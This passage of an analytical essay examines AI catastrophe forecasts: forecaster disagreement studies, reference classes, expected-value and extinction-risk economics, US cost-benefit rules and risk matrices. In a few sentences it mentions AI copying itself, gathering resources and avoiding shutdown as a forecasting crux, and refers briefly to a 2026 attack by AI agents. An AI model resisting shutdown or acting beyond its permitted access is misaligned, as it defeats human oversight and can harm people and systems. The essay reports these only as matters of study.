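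More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open mathematics problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but its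 score had reached 94% by September.

"Almost everyone" may be too strong. In a different survey, about AI progress in 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* rates most of the survey's medians as fairly good, with one large miss of 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Many of Todd's examples are also benchmarks that tend to rise together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent examples would. Todd adds that most forecasters, including himself, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

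### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller study on a narrower subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and talked, sometimes by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

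The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This excludes permanent rule by AI over a large, prosperous population, so the estimates cover fewer outcomes than Carlsmith's.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
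|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of work requiring thought, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The estimates differed by a factor of 250 at the start and about 170 at the end. Not all of that narrowing came from argument, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk received more attention after GPT-4's release.

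Each side could summarise the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for cruxes, questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates. A crux's value depends on how likely each answer is and how much it would change the estimate. For example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might think a crux has a 20% chance of being answered yes, and expect to move to 6.2% if it is and to 29.7% if it isn't. The weighted average must equal the starting estimate, and it does: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

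One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, so another seven years of evidence might leave about 95% of the disagreement.

The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether it changed their views.

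The last row of the table covers a much wider set of harms, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The agreement there suggests that the sceptics do not consider AI harmless. Some of them called a 1% risk of extinction far too high. They mainly expected dangerous changes to arrive much later and doubted that AI could easily kill everyone.

The participants in this study were chosen because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. Public estimates differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, who puts the risk at effectively zero. In the survey, the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people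 are more likely to study it.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares arguments about AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast, also finds that people disagree mainly about what causes what and what will happen, while moral differences seem to matter less.

### Faster progress and the chance of catastrophe

Many people have reacted to the failed benchmark forecasts by raising their estimates of catastrophe. How far they should go depends on what those estimates assumed about progress. If a catastrophe would require AI that outperforms people at most work, its probability has two parts:

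P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(such AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe, if such AI exists by then)

The benchmark results mainly bear on the first part, the chance of such AI. The sceptics already put that at 90%. Raising it to 100% without changing the second part would lift their final estimate from 0.12% to about 0.13%. The concerned group put it at 88%, so its final estimate would barely change either. The two groups' final estimates differed by more than a factor of 100 because of disagreements that mathematics scores could not resolve.

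But the second part depends on timing, because people have much less time to learn how to control powerful AI if it arrives in 2030 instead of 2080. The tournament's superforecasters took something like this into account, since their forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled if advanced AI arrived by 2070. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, half of the experts' 3%. Even a superforecaster who is now sure that AI will arrive early could therefore stay well below the experts without contradiction.

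Forecasts for the near future have more reason to change. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at 1 in 1,000,000, and of AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. Estimates that low over eight years depend heavily on the belief that AI will remain weak throughout. People who gave a 2.3% chance to a result that arrived in 2025 should now have less confidence in that belief, though the evidence doesn't show what the new estimates should be.

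AI models can also score highly on tests without having the expected effects. The forecasters whom Todd scored underestimated progress on tests but were right about GDP and jobs. The same may be true of harm, because even if a model can plan an attack, carrying it out requires equipment and access, and defenders may stop it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since an attack may happen much faster than GDP changes.

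### Reference classes and the case against forecasts

The two groups in the 2023 study chose different reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to the event being forecast to supply a base rate. The sceptics began with the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with humans, whose arrival on most continents often led to the extinction of large mammals.

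The choice of reference class can largely determine the estimate. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which might suggest an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 300,000 per year, or about 0.025% by 2100. In North America, around 70% of the genera of large mammals disappeared at about the time people spread there, although the climate was changing too. The second figure is nearly 3,000 times the first, and neither class includes a species that built something more capable than itself.

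The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), made this problem the first step of a broader argument. They start from the principle that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not reject. An unexplained number is not a justification, so a forecaster has to support it with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement. They argue that all three are missing for AI.

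Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability, is perfect. Insurers' estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare, which is good enough to run a business. Political forecasters can treat a possible Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, as a kind of failed negotiation or withdrawal from a treaty. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

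Even a large class of relevant cases may not include any close in scale to the catastrophe being estimated. titotal uses records of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which follow a clear trend line relating the number of deaths to how often attacks happen. Extending that line to the death of all of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over the next 50 years. But the data support the line only over about a thousandfold range in deaths, and the estimate extends it another ten-millionfold. A slight bend in the line would change the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more.

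A theory can sometimes fill such a gap. Nobody has recorded a civilisation-ending asteroid impact, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can estimate how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin world farming. Nobody has a similar theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some researchers estimate the computing power needed for human-level AI by comparison with the brain, but that comparison is less reliable than the asteroid calculation and doesn't cover loss of control.

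Forecasters are left with judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The participants' written reasons contained ordinary speculation and few quantitative models.

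Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions doesn't solve this, since someone who forecasts elections well has no special authority on whether aliens will land. They also conclude that a habit of overestimating tail risks, the risks of very rare events, is "simply empirically undetectable". They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, distinguishing the two with 95% confidence would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score.

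That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation behind it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores comes from luck in which events happen. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would involve events with true probabilities below 1%, so organisers could test forecasters on those alone. Larger errors are easier to find. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, the probability that none will happen is about 5%. If none does, the person is probably overestimating. The same test needs about 30,000 events for estimates of 1 in 10,000.

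Better tests could therefore show whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events in general, but not whether they overestimate the probability of AI catastrophe in particular. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about election forecasters and aliens still applies.

They also suspect that estimates are too high. People who fear AI may be more likely to study or forecast it. A common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, which encourages uncertain people to choose the top of their range. titotal calls another cause "humility bias". A person who knows little about volcanoes might put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5% to avoid sounding overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so that answer would be 700 times too high.

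Some of what looks like inflation is correct, because an uncertain person's best single estimate is the mean of the possible risks, which is often well above the median. Biases can also make estimates too low, since people tend to expect the future to resemble the present and some avoid alarming information. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible underestimates because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI.

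They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because someone can check those. But on the 38 questions scored in 2025, individual forecasters were no more accurate than an extended trend line, so even this more modest use of forecasting needs care.

### Declining to give a number

People who defend catastrophe forecasts usually accept that the numbers are rough but argue that words are worse. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to phrases such as "highly unlikely", their answers varied widely. If two policymakers call a risk "negligible", one could mean 1% and the other one in a billion, and they may not notice that they disagree. Numbers don't fully solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described her 15% estimate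 of catastrophe as optimistic.

Contradictions are easier to spot when people state probabilities as numbers instead of words. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, they could consistently raise their catastrophe estimate to at most 1 in 10,000, because 1% of anything higher exceeds one in a million. If they expect that their estimate would then be much higher than that, their present estimate is too low.

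Changes in a forecast can also be useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the group's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. We can learn less from changes in AI catastrophe forecasts, because nobody will find out in two months whether a rise was justified.

*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* sets a stricter standard by requiring conclusive evidence that forecasts are accurate before they are used in policy advice. This would exclude forecasts to 2100 from policy for the rest of the century. Governments would still have to decide what to do about AI in the meantime, and they would rely on unstated expectations that were also untested.

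Someone who refuses to estimate a risk may still be making a judgement about its size, depending on what they recommend. A rule that the state may not restrict a technology until someone proves it dangerous needs no estimate, because it only assigns the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond such a rule when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares two probabilities and relies on the same thin evidence as the forecasts they reject. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high. This is a fair question, because a policy that helps when the risk is negligible may be far too weak when it is high.

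Their later work suggests that they see the dispute as a clash of whole worldviews. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains why there is little middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and why people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar, except that the two groups in that study understood each other and still disagreed.

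A person can also acknowledge uncertainty and still give figures, for example by using a range. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours methods that report two quantities, Belief and Plausibility, instead of a single probability.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that any estimate of a catastrophe's probability can depend on what people would do to prevent it. An asteroid on course for Earth might be very unlikely to kill everyone because people would try to deflect it, so the low probability would not be a reason to do nothing. Estimates for AI have the same ambiguity. The 2023 groups differed partly over how well society would respond to danger, and some participants lowered their figures because governments had begun to pay attention. A figure of 0.12% may therefore depend on precautions that a government has yet to take. Forecasters could avoid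 this ambiguity by giving two probabilities, one with a specified policy in place and one without it.

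## Expected value when stakes are extreme

For an action whose possible outcomes have values x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected value is:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

If a dam has a 2% chance of failing and the flood would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $20 million. A planner who uses expected value would pay up to $20 million to remove the risk, while one who prepares only for the most likely case would spend nothing, because the dam will probably hold.

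Expected value also puts very different risks on one scale. A 1% chance of a million deaths gives 10,000 expected deaths, while a 0.1% chance of 100 million deaths gives 100,000. Governments often neglect unlikely disasters of this size. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) found no public cost-benefit assessment by a US regulator that tried to put a value on regulating misaligned AI or preventing bioterrorism.

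An outcome's value need not be proportional to money or deaths. Expected utility replaces each xᵢ with u(xᵢ), a measure of how good the outcome is for the people concerned. For example, an even chance of doubling or halving someone's income raises their expected income by a quarter, but a person whose utility is the logarithm of income would be indifferent to the gamble, and one whose utility is −1/income would refuse it. Economists measure the curvature of u with a number γ, which is 1 for the logarithm and 2 for −1/income. The higher γ is, the less extra income is worth to people who already have plenty.

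The usual argument for this approach is that people who ignore its rules contradict themselves. Someone who pays $30 for a ticket worth $100 if a catastrophe happens, and $80 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't, has spent $110 and will get back only $100 either way. Critics reply that sensible people can refuse strange bets. Phillips-Robins answers that people can't avoid making decisions, because a person at a crossing either crosses or waits, and a regulator who does nothing about a risk has also made a choice.

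This argument supports consistency, but a perfectly consistent person can still be badly wrong about the probability of a catastrophe. Any error in that probability produces a proportional error in the expected value. In the 2023 study of sceptical and concerned forecasters, the two groups' initial median estimates differed by a factor of 250. With eight billion people alive, an extinction probability of 0.001 gives 8 million expected deaths, and a probability of 0.25 gives 2 billion.

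The gap between the low and high estimates doesn't matter for some decisions. If the whole world valued each life at the $10 million that US agencies use, a policy that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $8 trillion on the low estimate and $2 quadrillion on the high one. Either value would justify spending $1 trillion. A policy that cost $100 trillion, nearly a year of world output, would be worthwhile only on the high estimate.

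### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used expected utility to ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024. In his simplest model, people use a powerful AI for T years. Consumption per person, c, grows at a rate g each year, and extinction has a probability of about δ each year, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). If it does, people keep the higher consumption forever. Society chooses T to maximise:

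e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here c₀ is consumption today and death has a utility of zero. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Society should therefore stop when v reaches g/δ.

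With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, and the best choice depends heavily on the curvature of utility:

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. That is below today's value of 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever γ is. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and doubling one of them changes the answer under logarithmic utility from 40 years of use to none.

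Oddly, the logarithmic version implies that society would accept a higher total extinction risk when the annual risk is 0.5% than when it is 1%. At 0.5%, society would run the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of about 50%. Consumption would end up more than a million times higher, and logarithmic utility keeps rising with consumption even at that level. This is a good reason to doubt that logarithmic utility describes what people want at such extremes.

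In Jones's second model the extinction risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting under different assumptions about what AI brings:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
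| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ = 2, even infinite consumption adds little value because utility has an upper limit. If today's consumption is 1, Jones's value of life gives a yearly utility of 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Each year counts for 2% less than the one before, half because of the death rate and half because of discounting, after allowing for births. Infinite consumption from now on is therefore worth 7/0.02, or 350, while ordinary growth without AI is worth 325. A gamble on infinite consumption is worth taking only if the chance of survival is at least 325/350, or about 93%.

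The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. If AI also halves the death rate, each future year counts only 1.5% less than the one before, and infinite consumption is worth 7/0.015, or about 467. The required chance of survival falls to 325/467, or about 70%. The result doesn't depend on valuing a larger population, because a selfish person who discounts the future by 1% a year would make the same calculation.

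Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. When Jones lowered the discount rate far enough, the extinction risk acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stayed the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%.

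Under these limits, the disagreement between forecasters can seem decisive or irrelevant, depending on the assumed benefits of AI. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% is far below the 4.9% limit and the concerned group's 20% is far above it. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, which is above both estimates.

Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but a third option may be better than both. With γ = 2, 10% growth and a halved death rate, adopting an AI with a 20% extinction risk today is worth about 366, compared with 325 for never adopting it. If ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 10%, waiting is worth about 394. Jones acknowledges that his models leave out delay and investment in safety. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, an extension of his work on an effective altruism forum, added the option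 of a pause. Its author reported in August 2025 that a coding error had affected the results, and that corrected code makes a pause the best choice in some cases.

Jones also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person faces the same risk in both. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover or have descendants. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than the table implies.

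### Spending to reduce the risk

In the companion paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that people will develop AI anyway and asked how much they should pay to make it safer. He starts by calculating that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

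His model adds an estimate of what the money achieves. If society spends a share s of GDP each year for T years, the remaining extinction risk is:

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable part which a full year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline has a 1% risk at the end of ten years, with φ and ξ both at 50%. It places no value on future generations. In a draft from March 2025, he reported these results:

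| Assumption changed | Best annual spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also drew random values for the uncertain inputs 10 million times. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, although a third of the draws gave zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In the abstract of the chapter he published later that year, he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios.

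The draft's figures seem much too high, even on its own assumptions. Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP, and in the model it removes only two-thirds of that risk. The calculation appears to mix units, measuring the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of spending in ten-year periods. With both in years, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, and 15.8% would be best if the risk were 10% instead of 1%. In the table, only the case that includes a future generation still justifies any spending, and the best amount in that case falls from 29.5% to under 3% of GDP.

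Spending on AI safety may still be worthwhile. The baseline assumes that spending a full year's GDP would lower the extinction risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, and early spending on a neglected problem may achieve far more per dollar. At Jones's value of life, cutting a 1% risk to 0.9% would be worth $10,000 per person. Over 20 years, that would justify spending about $500 per person a year, or 0.6% of GDP. Nobody has good data on whether that spending would achieve such a reduction.

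In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even if it counts only people alive today. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk of everyone's death by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $3.4 trillion to 340 million Americans. They prefer this argument to one based on all future generations because they think the latter would require sacrifices from people alive now that are too extreme for any democratic government to ask for.

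### When the expected loss has no limit

An expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 billion, and each tenfold larger loss is a tenth as likely. Each of these losses contributes $100 million to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss were a hundredth as likely, the total would be only about $111 million. A probability distribution has a fat tail when the chance of extreme outcomes falls slowly as their size increases, as in the infinite case.

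The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that fat tails come from ignorance. We estimate how variable the future is from limited data, and allowing for errors in that estimate raises the probability we should assign to extreme outcomes. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss of utility is then infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. Cost-benefit analysis would break down, because it would justify giving up almost anything to reduce the risk slightly.

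Real economic losses cannot exceed everything people have, so the infinity must come from the utility function. In Jones's function with γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. Utility is zero, the same as death, at a seventh of today's consumption and −93 at a hundredth, and it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the dismal theorem, this kind of utility function makes near-starvation so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

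Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. People accept small risks of death for a quicker journey or a better-paid job, so they don't behave as though any disaster were infinitely bad. If utility has a floor, the expected loss is finite and cost-benefit analysis works again. But the result may then depend heavily on where the analyst sets the floor, and there is little evidence to settle that for the collapse of a civilisation.

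In a later article (2011), Weitzman wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. That seems the right way to read the theorem. Extinction caused by AI would be a finite loss to the people now alive, so an analyst can calculate their expected loss. But the worst cases may still account for most of that expected loss, and a few years of experience with general-purpose AI cannot show how quickly the probability falls as the harm gets worse.

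### Tiny chances of enormous value

Expected value can also produce uncomfortable answers when the stakes are finite. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If so, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives on average, and would seem better than one certain to save a million people today. Someone who assumes a large enough future population can justify almost any project this way, however unlikely it is to work.

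Estimates of one in a billion are also rarely reliable, because most of such a small probability may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. This objection doesn't apply to the risk of AI catastrophe as most forecasters see it, since even 0.1% is higher than many risks governments already regulate. It applies more to claims about how much a single grant or research paper would reduce that risk.

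One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has allowed agencies to round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. But the result then depends on how people describe the risk. With a threshold of one in a million, an analyst would count a disaster that has a two in a million chance of happening, but could ignore it by dividing it into ten versions that each have a two in ten million chance.

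Another solution is to put a ceiling on utility, as Jones's models do when γ is 2 or more. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every solution has a drawback. Imagine a person who is certain to live one more happy year. They can exchange this for a 99% chance of ten happy years, and then keep making exchanges that each multiply the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.99. Each exchange looks good, but after 1,000 of them, the person has given up a certain year for about a 1 in 23,000 chance of an unimaginably long life.

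Someone who wants to avoid that result must either refuse one of the exchanges, turning down a life ten times longer to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or say that each exchange is an improvement but all of them together are not. The second option means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A ceiling on utility amounts to refusing an exchange. Such a ceiling seems easier to accept for one person's consumption than for the number of lives saved, because the millionth person rescued has as much to lose as the first.

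### Estimates that look too good

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is unbiased, so choosing the option with the highest estimated value usually means overestimating it. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Suppose ten safety projects are each worth exactly 100, and an analyst's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 30. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 146 on average, so whoever funds that project should expect it to be worth about 46 less than estimated.

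To correct for errors in estimates, analysts should move each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and move less reliable estimates further. If the projects' true values have a standard deviation of 10 and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 30, only a tenth of an estimate's difference from the average is likely to be real. If the average is 100, an estimate of 146 should then become about 105.

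This correction keeps the expected value formula and changes only the numbers in it, but it needs a record of similar projects. An analyst assessing a charity that distributes bed nets can compare it with many earlier programmes, while one comparing ways to prevent an AI takeover has no completed cases to use. Estimates of these projects' value may also be wrong by a factor of a thousand rather than a few per cent, so the project that looks best may simply be the one whose value the analyst has overstated the most.

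### How much future is there to save?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people overstate the value of reducing existential risk because they forget about later risks. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts with a simple model in which each century has the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk adds one more. If the risk is 1% per century, the future is worth 99 centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk still adds only one. A higher risk makes prevention more urgent but also shortens the expected future, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

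The result changes if humanity is passing through a short dangerous period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and only 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 10,000 more, so removing the 20% risk adds about 2,000 centuries in expectation. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports such a sharp fall in risk. Some people expect advanced AI to cause this fall, because a system that reliably shares human goals might help prevent later disasters. But they would have to show that such a system is likely and that it would keep the risk low for thousands of centuries.

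In a second paper, *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad adds that a very long future requires very low extinction risk. For even a one in a million chance of surviving a billion years, humanity would need to keep its average extinction risk below about 1.4 in a million per century. He also questions the assumption that future populations will be enormous, since people may choose to have fewer children.

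These arguments weaken the case for valuing risk reduction by counting trillions of future people. They have almost no effect on calculations like Shulman and Thornley's, which count the benefit to people alive now. Even on Thorstad's simple model, saving a century of human life is worth a great deal.

### Cost-benefit rules in the United States

US agencies must analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB published the first version in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. On 31 January 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* required OMB to revoke the new version and restore the 2003 one. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB did so in February 2025, less than a year after the 2023 version took effect.

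The change matters for any harm far in the future. The 2003 circular has standard discount rates of 3% and 7% a year, though it allows lower ones for effects on later generations. The 2023 version's rate started at 2% and gradually fell to 1.1% for effects in the late 2100s. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $1,150 today at 7%, $52,000 at 3%, and $138,000 at a constant 2%.

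The 2003 text has little on catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. It allows agencies to present several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each one is, and advises them to consider more research before making a rule. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (2022), the legal scholar Daniel Farber complains that the text doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. He suggests borrowing language from the rules for environmental impact statements. The wording in Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) would require agencies to consider even unlikely catastrophic outcomes if credible scientific evidence supports them and they are not pure conjecture.

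Phillips-Robins wants agencies to estimate probabilities even for these risks. He would also require a written justification beside the numbers, since multiplying a very low probability by a very large loss can give a badly wrong answer. Farber is less confident that probabilities can always be estimated. He argues that if two models of a danger disagree completely, the truth may be something neither includes. He therefore also discusses rules that don't require a single probability, such as maxmin, which picks the option with the best worst case.

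Executive Order 14192 is a further obstacle because it requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one they propose, and to offset the new costs. The required offsets don't depend on a rule's benefits, so a rule that prevented a catastrophe would need the same offsets as an equally costly rule with no benefits, unless it qualified for an exemption such as the one for national security.

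Agencies without an agreed probability can still use break-even analysis, which the 2003 circular allows, to work out how large an uncertain benefit must be to justify a rule's cost. Suppose a rule on AI safety costs $5 billion a year. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, so the rule breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of extinction by about 1.5 in a million.

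People who disagree about the risk can each compare that figure with their own estimate. If the sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 were all extinction risk and the same every year, the rule would have to remove about 9% of it. With the concerned group's estimate of 20%, removing about one part in 2,000 would be enough. A regulator could then ask engineers whether the rule is likely to remove a tenth of the risk. If so, both groups should support the rule.

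## Risk matrices and risk tiers

Calculating an expected value requires a figure for every probability and every harm. Many organisations avoid this by using a risk matrix, where assessors choose one category for how likely a risk is and another for how severe it would be. AI developers' safety frameworks also use levels, but most of these describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm.

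### How a matrix is built

To build a risk matrix, an organisation divides probability and harm into ranges, most often five of each. It gives each range a label and usually a score, then colours the cells where the ranges meet. Green generally means a risk is acceptable, yellow means someone should watch it and reduce it if possible, and red means someone must reduce it. Assessors place each risk in a cell, often at a joint meeting, and the organisation deals with the highest-rated risks first.

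Matrices are cheap, quick to use and easy to read. Talbot (2018), a security risk consultant, finds that they keep workshops on track and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the ratings. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, notes that people often defend them as the only option when numerical data are scarce, as they usually are for AI catastrophes.

### Cox's results

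The best-known criticism is mathematical. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. Even carefully defined categories have this problem. Suppose a matrix has tenfold bands, so that one likelihood band runs from 1% to 10% and the next from 10% to 100%, and one severity band runs from 1 million to 10 million deaths:

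| Risk | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 9 million | 810,000 | 1–10% |
| B | 1.1% | 1.1 million | 12,100 | 1–10% |
| C | 11% | 1.1 million | 121,000 | 10–100% |

A and B share a cell, although A is 67 times larger. Cox calls this range compression. C ranks above A because it is in a higher likelihood band and the same severity band, even though A has almost seven times as many expected deaths.

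*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example of Cox's, based on a US military standard. One fault leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category, so the weekly leak gets the higher risk rating because each leak is larger. But the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

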